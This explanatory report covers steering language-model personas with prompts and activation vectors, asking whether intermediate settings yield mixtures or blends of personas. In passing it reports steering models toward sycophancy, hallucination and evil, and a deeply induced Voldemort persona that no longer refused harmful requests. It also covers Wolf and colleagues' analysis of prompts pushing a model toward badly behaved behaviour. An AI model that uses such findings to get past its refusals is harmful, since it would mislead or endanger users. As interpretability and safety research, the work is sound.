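# Mixtures of personas across responses and blended personas within a response

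## Personas, steering strength and the trouble with averages

A large language model can write in the voice of many different characters, or personas, such as a patient tutor, a flatterer or a blunt critic. Researchers can push a model part of the way from one persona to another with a prompt or by changing the numbers inside the network while it runs. They usually measure the result as an average over many responses, which can mislead. Suppose a model somewhere between critic and flatterer answers the same question ten times, and a judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for flattery. The mean is 50. Five answers may have scored 0 and five 100, so that half read like the critic's work and half like the flatterer's. Or all ten may have scored about 50, with each reading like the work of one mildly flattering character.

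The five-and-five outcome is a mixture of personas, and the all-near-50 outcome is a blend. The critic and the flatterer are the endpoint personas, and a setting that puts average behaviour between them is an intermediate setting. The difference between a mixture and a blend matters most for unwanted traits. A developer would want to know whether a mean malice score of 5 comes from one wholly malicious response in twenty or from faint unpleasantness in every response.

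### How a model produces a response

A token is the smallest unit of text that a language model handles. It can be a word, a piece of a word, or sometimes a single character. For Anthropic's model Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then samples a token, meaning that it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the response is complete.

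The same prompt can give different responses because the model samples each token. Suppose a user asks whether the opening of a novel is any good, and the model gives "What" (as in "What a gripping start") a probability of 0.6 and "The" (as in "The first page drags") a probability of 0.4. About six responses in ten will then open with praise. The model computes each later token from everything before it, so one early token can push the whole response toward praise or criticism.

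The odds also depend on a setting called temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less lopsided before the draw. A temperature of 0.5, as Raschka shows in a worked example, amounts to squaring each probability and rescaling the results so that they again sum to 1. The 0.6 and 0.4 of the novel example would become 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and the critic's opening would never appear. A researcher who works at temperature 0 may therefore see only one persona for a given question where ordinary sampling would turn up two. (Responses from online services can vary a little even at temperature 0. The cause, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, is that the number of requests a server handles at once affects how its arithmetic rounds.)

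### Personas and steering vectors

A persona is a recognisable character, with fairly stable traits, values and manner, that a model shows in its text. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) traces personas to the way developers train models. A model first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which lets it play a character by predicting what that character might say. Further training then teaches it to play one character, the helpful "Assistant" that chatbot users meet, though it can still play the others.

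One way to reach them is the persona vectors method, for which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) gives a plain account. The method needs only a trait and a description of it. At each layer of the network, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation, written h. The researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that lack it, by putting opposite instructions in front of the questions. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, average the activations over the tokens of each response, then over all the responses of each kind, and subtract:

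v = (mean activation on responses showing the trait) − (mean activation on responses lacking it)

The result, v, is a steering vector. To steer the model, they add a multiple of it to the activation at a chosen layer every time the network runs:

h → h + m·v

The number m is the steering strength. If activations had only two numbers, and their mean was (3, 1) for flattering responses and (1, 1) for the others, v would be (2, 0). Steering at a strength of 0.5 would then change an activation of (1.2, 0.7) to (2.2, 0.7). Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Anthropic's researchers steered a model with such vectors to check that each one produces the trait it is named for. The model flattered its users when steered with the sycophancy vector and made things up when steered with the hallucination vector.

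A negative m pushes toward the opposite trait, and too large an m in either direction makes the text incoherent. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), responses became gibberish above a strength of 0.4. Zeng and colleagues used strengths up to 2.5, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers strengths from 1 to 20. These numbers are not comparable because steering vectors differ in length and researchers add them at different places in the network, so "half strength" is meaningful only within a single experiment.

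A model with half the vector added need not write as half the character, because steering affects the text only through the probabilities of tokens. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out how those probabilities change in a simplified model, then tested their predictions on eleven real ones. As the strength m grows, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and falls again, and tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens that belong to it. This pattern is compatible with either a mixture or a blend. At a fixed strength every response gets the same m·v, so differences between responses to the same question come from sampling. The added vector may leave both the critic's opening and the flatterer's opening likely, which would produce a mixture, or it may favour words that suit a character in between,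 which would produce a blend.

### Prompts as graded pressure

Prompts can also steer a model more or less strongly. The simplest steering prompt is a role description in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) used about 2,000 role descriptions, including "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony". A qualifier such as "somewhat" or "extremely" adjusts how much of a trait the model is told to show, and Anthropic's researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it.

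A run of example answers works differently. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) placed up to 128 question-and-answer exchanges before the test question. Each exchange asked whether the model would make a given statement, and the yes-or-no answer fitted a target persona, such as a psychopathic one. The number of examples plays much the same role as m. As it increased, the probability of the persona's answer rose slowly, then fast, then levelled off.

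The prompt "Be somewhat flattering" explicitly describes an intermediate character. Twenty answers in a psychopath's voice are instead evidence for the full-strength character, and a model might respond to weak evidence by showing that persona only some of the time. Both prompts can still produce the same mean.

### Trait scores and why researchers average them

Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a second language model, called the judge, score them. The judge receives a response and a description of the trait, and returns a score, usually from 0 to 100. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), the judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which gives one score for the trait and another for clarity and coherence. The study also checks the judge against human ratings.

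Most studies then publish the mean score at each strength. This is reasonable, because they usually test whether a vector works at all, and a rising mean is enough to show that it does. The experiments are also large. Zeng and colleagues examined 53 traits in two models, and a full sweep for one trait covered five layers and six strengths and took around ten hours on a graphics processor. They sorted traits by mean score and kept each prompt's score for only 22 traits, so nobody can check what the means for the other 31 consisted of.

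A published score can also average over questions and over a judge's possible ratings. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the model answers each of 100 questions once, always taking the most probable token, and the 100 scores are averaged. A mean of 50 could come from 50 questions that always bring out one persona and 50 that always bring out the other, in which case sampling any one question repeatedly would show no variation in persona. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), the score of a single response is itself an average of four possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities that the judge assigns to them. If the judge divided the probability evenly between the lowest and highest ratings, the score would fall in the middle, even though the response may not be middling in any way.

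When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant, their judge sorted each response by the kind of speaker it presented (the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman entity or a mystical voice), and they plotted the share of each kind at each steering strength. This keeps far more information than a mean, but it assigns each response to only one category, so the plot would not show that a response blended two kinds of speaker.

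A mean score can hide large differences between responses. Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with a vector for "evil" taken from a less restrained version of the same model. The evil score peaked at 61.61 ± 44.42. If 44.42 is a standard deviation, it is close to the maximum of about 48.6 for scores between 0 and 100 with that mean, which would require every response to score either 0 or 100. So most responses must have scored near the ends of the scale, and few can have been moderately evil. This fits the researchers' observation that some responses still refused, after the model's written reasoning had turned back toward its safety policy. The result looks much like a mixture, but the spread may come partly from the questions, if some drew evil answers every time and others never did.

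### What the shape of a curve leaves open

The mean score often rises steadily with steering strength, but this does not show that each response changes steadily too. On the basis of such a curve, *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes steering as a set of "precise, continuous control knobs", which is a fair description of its effect on the average.

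Let the flatterer's responses have a mean score of a, and the critic's a mean score of b. If a share w of the responses come from the flatterer and the rest from the critic, the overall mean is

mean = w·a + (1 − w)·b

which gives w = (mean − b)/(a − b). Every mean between b and a corresponds to some share between 0 and 1. So whatever curve a blend can trace between the endpoints, a mixture can trace too, if the share of flattering responses changes with m in the right way. The table takes a = 100 and b = 0 and shows two invented curves at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

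| Curve | Mean scores | Read as a mixture | Read as a blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 25, 50, 75 | 25%, 50%, then 75% of responses score 100 and the rest score 0 | Every response scores about 25, then 50, then 75 |
| Steep | 2, 50, 98 | 2%, 50%, then 98% of responses score 100 and the rest score 0 | Every response scores about 2, then 50, then 98 |

The steep curve is more likely to mislead people, because a sudden jump looks like a switch between two characters. It could be one, but it could also be a single character that changes quickly as m increases and is still consistent and moderately flattering at a strength of 1. Steepness measures only how fast the average changes, not what any one response is like.

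The results of Bigelow and colleagues show how hard this problem is to solve. The probability of the persona's answer follows a steep S-shaped curve as the number of examples or the steering strength changes, and somewhere along each curve it is one half. At that point, the model might be answering as the target persona half the time and as its usual self the other half, or it might be answering as one undecided character who could go either way on each question. A single "yes" or "no" is too short to show which. The researchers also fitted their mathematical account to averages of behaviour, and they note that it describes averages better than raw data.

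When a model's average behaviour lies between two personas, each response may belong wholly to one of them (a mixture), or every response may show the same character in between (a blend). One way to distinguish them is to collect many responses to the same prompt at the same setting and look at the individual scores, which should cluster near the two personas for a mixture and around the middle for a blend. Another is to look at token probabilities within a response. Suppose one persona is a flatterer and a response opens with two sentences of praise. A mixture implies that the flatterer's words become much more likely for the rest of the response, while under a blend their probabilities should stay about as moderate as they were at the start.

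## Four things an intermediate setting can produce

Besides mixtures and blends, an intermediate setting can produce alternation, where a response switches back and forth between the two personas, and incoherence, where a response takes positions that no single character would take together. Individual alternating and incoherent responses can score around 50, just as blended ones do, so a cluster of middling scores is not enough to show a blend.

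The table illustrates the four outcomes with two endpoint personas, a cautious financial adviser (A) and a reckless one (B). A user with $20,000 in savings asks whether to invest it in a friend's new restaurant, and a model at an intermediate setting replies. The answers are invented.

| Outcome | Definition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Each response belongs wholly to A or wholly to B, and which one varies from response to response | One response: "No. New restaurants close all the time. Leave the money in the bank." Another: "Put it all in! You'll be rich by summer." |
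| Blend | Every response shows the same coherent character, whose traits lie between those of A and B or combine them | "Put in $3,000, which you could stand to lose, and read the lease first. If the place is still busy in six months, think about adding more." |
| Alternation | One response contains some stretches that belong wholly to A and others that belong wholly to B | "Leave the money in the bank. New restaurants close all the time. Oh, put it all in! You'll be rich by summer. Never invest what you can't afford to lose." |
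| Incoherent response | One response holds incompatible stances that no single character would hold together, and it does not divide into stretches by A and B | "You can't afford to lose a cent of this, which is why you should hand it all over without seeing the accounts." |

Mixtures and blends describe what a setting produces over many responses, while alternation and incoherence appear within a single response. One setting can therefore produce several outcomes at once, such as six cautious responses in ten, three reckless ones and one that alternates. One response is not enough to identify a mixture, because a cautious answer could equally come from a model that is always cautious.

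Alternation gradually becomes incoherence as the stretches get shorter. A reader needs about a sentence to recognise a speaker, so if the advice flips every few words, the reader can't attribute it to either persona. Xu and colleagues obtained a borderline case halfway between a pediatrician and a trial lawyer. They labelled the answer incoherent, although its sentences more or less alternate between welcoming and rejecting a criticism.

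### What makes a blend genuine

An ingenious reader can invent a character to fit almost any text. For example, the incoherent answer in the table could come from a drunk adviser. A response is a genuine blend only if one character could hold all its stances, the same character appears in answers to other questions, and that character predicts new answers better than "A or B" does.

In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model might count as minds, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call a character a persona only if researchers can identify it again and its beliefs, values and traits broadly cohere. The adviser who would risk $3,000 on a restaurant should therefore be recognisable when asked about other subjects. Asked about a motorcycle trip through the Andes, this adviser might say to go, but with a guide and good insurance.

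The prediction condition adapts an idea from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, whose work Beckmann and Butlin discuss. Goldstein and Lederman hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, and that the attributed set should be coherent and fairly simple. The rival to the blend theory is that each new answer will come from A or from B, with some probability of each. If the user asks about ten more ventures, the rival theory predicts that every answer will recommend staking nothing or everything, while the blend theory predicts ten modest stakes. The questions have to be new because anyone can write a character description that fits answers they have already seen.

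Xu and colleagues give an example of what such a character might look like. They steered a model halfway from a cautious accountant to an impulsive street artist, then asked about a job offer in an unfamiliar city. One of their methods follows a curved path that stays close to the model's activations for actual persona descriptions. On that path, the model's answer was to spend a day on the company's finances, visit the city if possible, and accept only if both the numbers and the feel of the place were right. One person could hold this rule, and that person should turn down a well-paid job in a city that felt wrong, which the accountant might accept. Responses on the curved path were also somewhat more alike across a dialogue than those on a straight line between the two personas (average similarity of 0.71 against 0.62). This is weak evidence that the character recurs, since different characters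 can produce similar wording.

### Middle values and combinations

The adviser with the $3,000 stake has a middle value on one trait, appetite for risk. A blend can also take different traits from each endpoint at full strength. If A is cautious and formal and B is reckless and funny, a blended adviser might be cautious and funny. A judge who rated only caution would give this adviser the same score as A and miss the blend.

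Some pairs of traits can be blended at a middle value but can't both appear at full strength. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) analyzes a simplified mathematical model of adding two steering vectors at once. If the vectors are at right angles, as they would be for unrelated traits, both traits can appear at close to full strength. If the vectors point in partly opposite directions, at least one trait stays well short of full strength, however much of the second vector is added. Caution and recklessness are opposites, so an adviser between them has to give up some of each. The proof assumes that small changes to the activations change trait scores roughly in proportion, which may not hold at high steering strengths.

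Evil and hallucination are easier to combine. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) steered two small open models with several persona vectors at once. At each token, the method finds the layer of the network that is currently most receptive to each persona and adds that persona's vector there, so all the vectors are active at every token.

For one prompt written to bring out evil answers, the unsteered model suggested listening and negotiation. With SYNC, the model described deceptive tactics and attributed them to the "Red Vipers", a criminal organisation that it had made up and presented as real. The scheming and the invention fit together well here, since a con man with a fictitious criminal past could have written the whole response.

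One striking answer does not show that the character recurs. To see how far a second trait spread, the researchers also scored responses for traits the prompt was not meant to bring out, such as hallucination on a prompt about evil. For the set of traits that included these two, the scores rose with steering strength in both models, but only by about 0.1 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale over the whole range of strengths. These scores are averages, so they cannot show how often both traits appeared in the same response. They also come from a single AI judge that the researchers did not check against human ratings.

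Prompting a model to combine two personas does not always produce a blend. In *BILLY* (2025), prompting a model to be both a creative professional and an environmentalist moved its activations toward the first persona and away from the second, while merging the two personas' steering vectors moved them toward both. Merging can also fail. When Wicaksana and colleagues merged vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy, computed from differences in mean activations, the traits that a prompt did not target became very slightly weaker as steering increased.

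Even a successful combination may add little. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), responses that were both impersonal and thorough beat responses in either style alone, but responses that were both impersonal and concise had no clear advantage over either style alone. (The paper calls its combinations mixtures, but in this report's terms they are attempted blends.) *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that combined persona attributes can interact, settle into a stable configuration or collapse, depending on the task, so adding up the effects of individual attributes is not a reliable way to predict the effect of combining them.

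### Alternation and mixtures made on purpose

With most steered models, researchers have to infer the outcome from the text. Two systems choose the persona explicitly, so researchers know which persona produced what.

*Persona Switch* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2026) describes a method that can alternate between plain and role-play prompting within a response. For each step in its reasoning, the model writes two versions, one from the plain question and one with a role-play prompt in front. The software adds the version with the higher confidence to the response, then repeats the process for the next step. It measures confidence by how far the most probable token leads the second most probable, averaged over the step. In one puzzle about people swapping presents, the plain and role-play responses both reached the wrong answer, but a response combining steps from each reached the right one.

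A reader would probably not notice where the response switches between prompts. Each new step continues all the text so far, including steps that came from the other prompt, and two personas working through the same puzzle sound much alike. The switches are hardest to notice when the endpoint personas differ little in manner.

*Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a method that mixes personas across responses. The method is meant to reproduce the variety of texts that a whole population writes, such as film reviews or short news items. For each response, the software randomly draws one persona from a set of 100, along with one real example text, and puts both in the prompt. The odds depend on the subject, so an art-house film might draw more reviews from critics than from casual viewers. Blending the personas within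 each response would defeat the purpose, because every review would then come from a mix of critic and action fan, while the population contains some people of each kind.

However, drawing a persona was not enough to reproduce the variety. On news items, the simulated texts scored 0.871 on a measure of how closely they matched real ones (higher is better). Without the example texts, the score fell to 0.552, even though the software still drew a persona for every response. A mixture of instructions therefore need not produce an equally varied mixture of texts.

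### Hard cases

**An ambivalent character, or two characters taking turns.** When Xu and colleagues steered along the straight line between the accountant and the artist, the model's answer to the job offer included "Part of me wants to carefully analyze the financials", while another part wanted to just go for it. Many people talk this way about job offers, though the researchers classed it as an internal contradiction. The answer has one speaker, who knows about both impulses and expects to stay up all night over them. In the alternating answer about the restaurant, neither adviser shows any awareness of the other. An ambivalent character should also be torn over other hard choices and fairly decided about easy ones, whereas two characters taking turns might disagree about anything.

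Dividing a text into voices does not establish that it has more than one speaker. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to identify distinct perspectives in the working that reasoning models write before they answer. In one model's attempt to rewrite a sentence, the judge found seven, including one that proposed bold alternatives and one that objected to any change of meaning. On transcripts of human debates with the names removed, the judge assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that it can separate different people, but not what it would do with one person arguing with herself. The researchers leave open whether the models simulate several speakers or a single mind that simulates them.

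**A pretending to be B.** A user might ask the cautious adviser to play a reckless one for fun, and the text could then match B's word for word. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish such shallow roles from deeper personas. They cite work in which an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, while a model in which the Voldemort character was more deeply induced did not. A good test is therefore a question that would make A stop playing B. If the user says that the transfer is going through tonight, A should drop the act, while B should cheer. Without such a question, a model that is sometimes B and sometimes A playing B would look like a single persona.

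**Always A on some questions and always B on others.** Suppose the model is cautious whenever it discusses money and reckless whenever it discusses mountaineering. The pooled scores form two clusters, but this is not a mixture in the table's sense because each question always gets the same persona. It may well be a combination blend, since many people are careful with money and careless on mountains, and a description of such a person would predict new answers better than a fixed chance of A or B. But if the split followed something no person would care about, such as whether the question had an even number of words, no character would explain it, and it would be more accurate to say that the question's wording selects the persona.

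**A mixture of two blends.** Two thirds of the responses might recommend a $3,000 stake, and the rest a $10,000 stake with a written contract. Each response would pass for a blend if read alone, but the responses don't all share one character. A researcher who checked only for A and B would miss this mixture, because its components are blends of the two. Bui and colleagues made mixtures of this sort deliberately. They drew several personas, had a model merge them into one description, and used that description for the response. Using one persona at a time gave a match with real news items of 0.871. Merging two raised it to 0.925, but merging eight gave only 0.870.

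### How the unit and the description change the label

How a text is labeled can depend on how much of it counts as one unit. If the unit is the sentence, the alternating answer about the restaurant is a mixture, because each sentence comes entirely from one adviser.

Kim and colleagues varied the unit in tests of Persona Switch, having the software choose between the plain and role-play versions at every token, at every step, or once per response. A single choice makes each response wholly plain or wholly role-play. Choosing at each step makes a response alternate between the two, and choosing at each token produces pieces too small for a reader to attribute to any speaker. The unit also affected accuracy. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, accuracy was 63.4% with one choice per response, 72.8% with a choice at each step and 71.4% with a choice at each token.

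A conversation can also alternate between personas even though every response in it is pure, for example by beginning with the cautious adviser and ending with the reckless one. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a conversation in which a model drifted from its usual assistant persona to one that claimed to be conscious. They then edited the model's stored activations from its own earlier turns, pushing them back toward the assistant persona without changing the text. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a ghost in the machine ten times out of ten before the edit and a language model ten times out of ten after it. Later responses in a conversation evidently depend on the persona of earlier ones, so ten responses from one conversation are much weaker evidence of a mixture or a blend than ten from separate conversations.

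The label also depends on how finely the endpoint personas are described. If A is "cautious", an adviser who suggests a $3,000 stake looks like a blend. If A is "a retired accountant who allows clients a small gamble once the bills are covered", the same advice may be exactly what A would say. A description can also leave out the trait that matters. In the SYNC example, rival steering methods produced answers about as evil as SYNC's, and only the hallucination score showed the difference.

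Both choices can let a researcher find whatever outcome they expected. The safest course is to fix the unit and write down how A and B would each answer a range of questions, before reading any responses from the intermediate setting.

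## The probability models behind mixtures and blends

Suppose the user asks again whether to put $20,000 of savings into a friend's restaurant. Let pA(y) be the probability that the cautious adviser, A, gives the whole response y, and let pB(y) be the same probability for the reckless adviser, B. A model at an intermediate setting gives y with probability p(y). Mixtures, alternation and blends correspond roughly to three ways of computing p from pA and pB. These can produce the same mean score but different probabilities for single tokens.

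### Drawing one persona for each response

A mixture is a weighted average of the two advisers' probabilities for whole responses:

p(y) = w·pA(y) + (1 − w)·pB(y)

The mixing weight w is the probability that a response comes from A. One way to sample from this formula is to pick an adviser by tossing a weighted coin and let that adviser write the entire response. A language model writes one token at a time, so it needs an equivalent rule for the next token.

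Let s be the text so far and t a possible next token. The probability that a response begins with s is w·pA(s) + (1 − w)·pB(s). The probability that it begins with s and goes on with t is w·pA(s)·pA(t|s) + (1 − w)·pB(s)·pB(t|s), where pA(t|s) is the probability that A writes t after s. Dividing the longer expression by the shorter one gives the probability of t:

p(t|s) = w(s)·pA(t|s) + (1 − w(s))·pB(t|s)

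w(s) = w·pA(s) / [w·pA(s) + (1 − w)·pB(s)]

This is still a weighted average, but the weight now depends on the text so far. The formula for w(s) is Bayes' rule, which revises a probability given evidence, here the response so far. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, because each new token multiplies the odds on A by the token's probability under A divided by its probability under B.

Suppose w is 0.5 and each token of a response is twice as likely under A as under B. The odds on A start at 1 to 1 and double with every token, so after five tokens they are 32 to 1. The weight on A rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5, 8/9, 16/17 and 32/33, or about 0.97. A mixture's token probabilities can therefore start halfway between the two advisers' and soon come close to one adviser's. A researcher who examined only the first token might mistake the mixture for a blend.

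A rare persona can come to dominate a response in the same way. If A is a malicious character with a starting weight of 0.05, five such tokens raise the weight to 0.63 and ten raise it to 0.98. Malice is still rare across all responses, but it is common among those that have begun maliciously.

Averaged over all responses, the weight on A stays at its starting value. Suppose w is 0.5, and A opens with "No" two thirds of the time and B one third of the time. Half of all responses then open with "No", and in those the weight on A rises to 2/3. In the other half it falls to 1/3, so the average is still 0.5. As the text grows, the weights of individual responses spread out towards 0 and 1, but their average doesn't change.

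At a temperature of 1, sampling token by token from these formulas gives the same distribution of responses as tossing the coin at the start. The model therefore need not contain anything that picks a persona before the first word. Lower temperatures make the more probable opening even more likely, so a mixture with a weight of 0.6 on A could show A in well over 60% of responses.

### Redrawing the persona at every token

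If the weight never changes, the rule for the next token looks almost the same:

p(t|s) = w·pA(t|s) + (1 − w)·pB(t|s)

This amounts to tossing the coin again before every token. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common way to combine language models in practice. The software averages two models' probabilities for the next token, samples a token from the result, and repeats.

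A blend with a constant weight can produce very different responses from a mixture. Suppose persona A always answers "No. Wait." and persona B always answers "Yes! Go." If the text already began with "No.", B would add "Kidding!", and if it began with "Yes!", A would add "Eventually." An equal mixture produces only "No. Wait." and "Yes! Go.", because the opening word moves the weight on A to 1 or 0. If the weight stays at 0.5, a quarter of responses are "No. Kidding!" and another quarter are "Yes! Eventually."

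At that weight, the coin picks the same adviser for only two tokens in a row on average, but a reader needs about a sentence to recognise who is speaking. If the adviser changed at only one token in twenty, the average run would be about twenty tokens, or roughly a sentence.

The text so far can also keep a response in one voice while the weight stays the same. After three cautious sentences, even the reckless adviser's most likely continuation may be cautious, in which case it hardly matters which adviser the coin picks.

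### Averaging log-probabilities

A third rule multiplies the two advisers' probabilities instead of adding them:

p(t|s) ∝ pA(t|s)^(1−λ) · pB(t|s)^λ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to sum to 1. The number λ runs from 0, which gives A, to 1, which gives B. The rule is also called log-averaging because it takes a weighted average of the two log-probabilities.

Suppose the response so far is "You should invest", and the next word is "nothing", "some" or "everything". The table shows what the two rules give when A strongly prefers "nothing" and B strongly prefers "everything".

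| Distribution | "nothing" | "some" | "everything" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious adviser (A) | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Reckless adviser (B) | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Averaging, one quarter B | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Log-averaging, one quarter B | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Averaging, half B | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Log-averaging, half B | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Averaging leaves "some" at 0.19 whatever the weights, because both advisers give it 0.19. Equal log-averaging raises it to about 0.52. This method takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities, which is about 0.09 for "nothing" and for "everything" but 0.19 for "some", and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A word therefore needs support from both advisers to be likely under log-averaging, whereas a high probability from one adviser is enough under averaging.

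Chan and colleagues prove that averaging and log-averaging each give the best compromise under a different penalty. Averaging minimises the penalty for leaving out what either adviser might say, so the result covers both. Log-averaging minimises the penalty for including what either adviser would not say, so the result keeps to what both might say. Both penalties use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but in opposite directions.

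Log-averaging is the natural model of a blend, but it produces one only if both personas give reasonable probability to some of the same answers. If A gave "nothing" 0.98, B gave "everything" 0.98 and both gave "some" 0.01, equal log-averaging would raise "some" only to about 0.05, and the two extremes would get 0.48 each.

Text that suits both personas in a blend may also be bland. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suited both. Multiplying probabilities token by token favoured phrases such as "a great guy", whose individual words are plausible after either prompt. When they multiplied the probabilities of complete answers instead, the method favoured "Carl Sagan", who was both a physicist and an author.

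They then compared the scores of 200 completions with GPT-2's probabilities for those completions after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for complete answers and only 0.090 for the token-by-token rule. This result comes from one pair of prompts in one old model, but the same could happen with personas. Token-by-token log-averaging might produce an adviser who says nothing that either A or B would object to, rather than one with a recognisable character of their own.

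The rules also differ in where they allow the mean score to fall. A mixture's mean always lies between the two personas' means. Chan and colleagues use this to explain why averaging two models' probabilities does not beat the better model. When they combined two prompts for the same model in other ways, accuracy exceeded the better prompt's on every kind of task they tried except multiple-choice questions. By the same reasoning, a mean trait score above or below both personas' means can't come from a mixture of those two personas alone.

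### What steering does to token scores

Steering at the end of the network comes close to log-averaging. The model's last step multiplies its activation h by a matrix W to give every token a score, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities that sum to 1. Adding a steering vector v with strength m to the last activation changes the scores from W·h to W·h + m·W·v, so each token's score changes in proportion to m.

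In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, this gives

pₘ(t|s) ∝ p₀(t|s) · exp(m·M(t))

where p₀ is the unsteered probability. M(t) measures how much likelier the token is in texts that show the trait than in texts used for contrast, as an average difference in log-probability. A token with M equal to log 2, for instance, doubles its probability relative to a token with M of 0 each time m increases by 1.

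If v were exactly B's last activation minus A's for the current text, steering from A towards B at strength λ would be log-averaging. Each token's score would be (1 − λ) times A's score plus λ times B's. In the restaurant example, steering with λ = 0.5 would turn A's probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 into 0.24, 0.52 and 0.24. In practice, v is an average over many texts, so it favours the same tokens by the same amount whatever the response already contains, and steering matches log-averaging only roughly.

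Real models also apply normalisation, which rescales the activation before the last multiplication. With steering at the last layer, this stretches or shrinks all the scores together, much as a change of temperature would. At very high strengths, the steering vector outweighs the rest of the activation, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the scores then approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt.

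Researchers usually steer in the middle of the network, where the argument for log-averaging no longer holds. The added vector still reaches the end of the network, but every later layer also applies nonlinear computations to the changed activation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues collect these further effects in one extra term. The term stays bounded as the steering strength m grows, so it matters little at extreme strengths but can matter a great deal at intermediate ones. A later layer might respond to half a vector weakly, fully or not at all, and its response might depend on whether the answer had opened cautiously. Steering at an earlier layer therefore need not follow any of the three rules.

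Shifts in token scores can also explain the S-shaped curves that many studies report. If some tokens belong to a trait and the others don't, and the log-odds of the trait's tokens rise in proportion to m, their total probability follows an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a version of this and saw mostly S-shaped curves in real models. They sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts, and a judge marked whether each response showed a trait. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a belief model to prompting and steering that also adds up log-odds.

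Even exact log-averaging of tokens can produce a mixture of responses, so the rule for a single token doesn't determine what whole responses will look like. In the restaurant example, about 24% of responses would recommend investing nothing, 52% some and 24% everything. Each later word depends on that choice. If both advisers tend to defend whatever the text has already recommended, each response will be consistently cautious, moderate or reckless.

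### How quickly a mixture settles

How quickly a mixture settles depends on how different the two personas' texts are. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) work this out for prompts in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write a model's probability distribution over text as a weighted sum of components, such as one for each source of its training data, and group these into a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. *PICLe* (2024) applies the same decomposition to personas, using a family of them instead of two components, with weights that depend on the prompt.

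The central lemma of Wolf and colleagues gives conditions under which the sum behaves like just one of its components. Let r be the odds on B once the model has seen the text s:

r = [(1 − w)/w] · [pB(s)/pA(s)]

For any continuation u that A might write, the lemma states that

| p(u|s)/pA(u|s) − 1 | ≤ r · max( pB(u|s)/pA(u|s), 1 )

After the five tokens in the earlier example, r is 1/32. If B is no likelier than A to write u, the mixture's probability for u is within about 3% of A's. Another lemma bounds the difference in behaviour. If continuations are scored from 0 to 100, the mixture's expected score is within 100r points of A's, or about 3 points here. The lemmas concern prompts, but they apply equally to the opening of a response, because the model conditions on both in the same way.

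r keeps falling only if new sentences keep differing in probability under the two personas. Wolf and colleagues call A β-distinguishable from B if, however much of A's text has come before, the log-probability of A's next sentence is on average more than β higher under A than under B. With β at 0.7, each sentence typically multiplies the odds of A by about 2. A persona with a starting weight of 0.05 then needs about 11 sentences to reach odds of 100 to 1. One that starts at 0.001, fifty times lower, needs about 17, because the number of sentences grows with the logarithm of the persona's rarity.

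These are averages, and some responses take longer. Wolf and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how much the log-probability ratio can vary. If its variance grows no faster than the number of sentences, the steady drift towards A eventually outweighs the chance variation, and long texts by A can nearly always be identified as A's.

Distinguishability can fail if B, continuing a text that A began, soon starts to write as A would. The weight may then stop changing before it reaches 0 or 1. This does not harm the response, because a weight between 0 and 1 matters only when the two personas would write different things next. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their result still holds if the gap between the components shrinks slowly enough.

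The same arithmetic applies to conversations, where the model's own replies also count as evidence. When a user pushes the model towards the badly behaved component and the model refuses, the refusal raises the weight on the well behaved one. The amount of text needed to guarantee misbehaviour therefore grows with the length of the model's replies.

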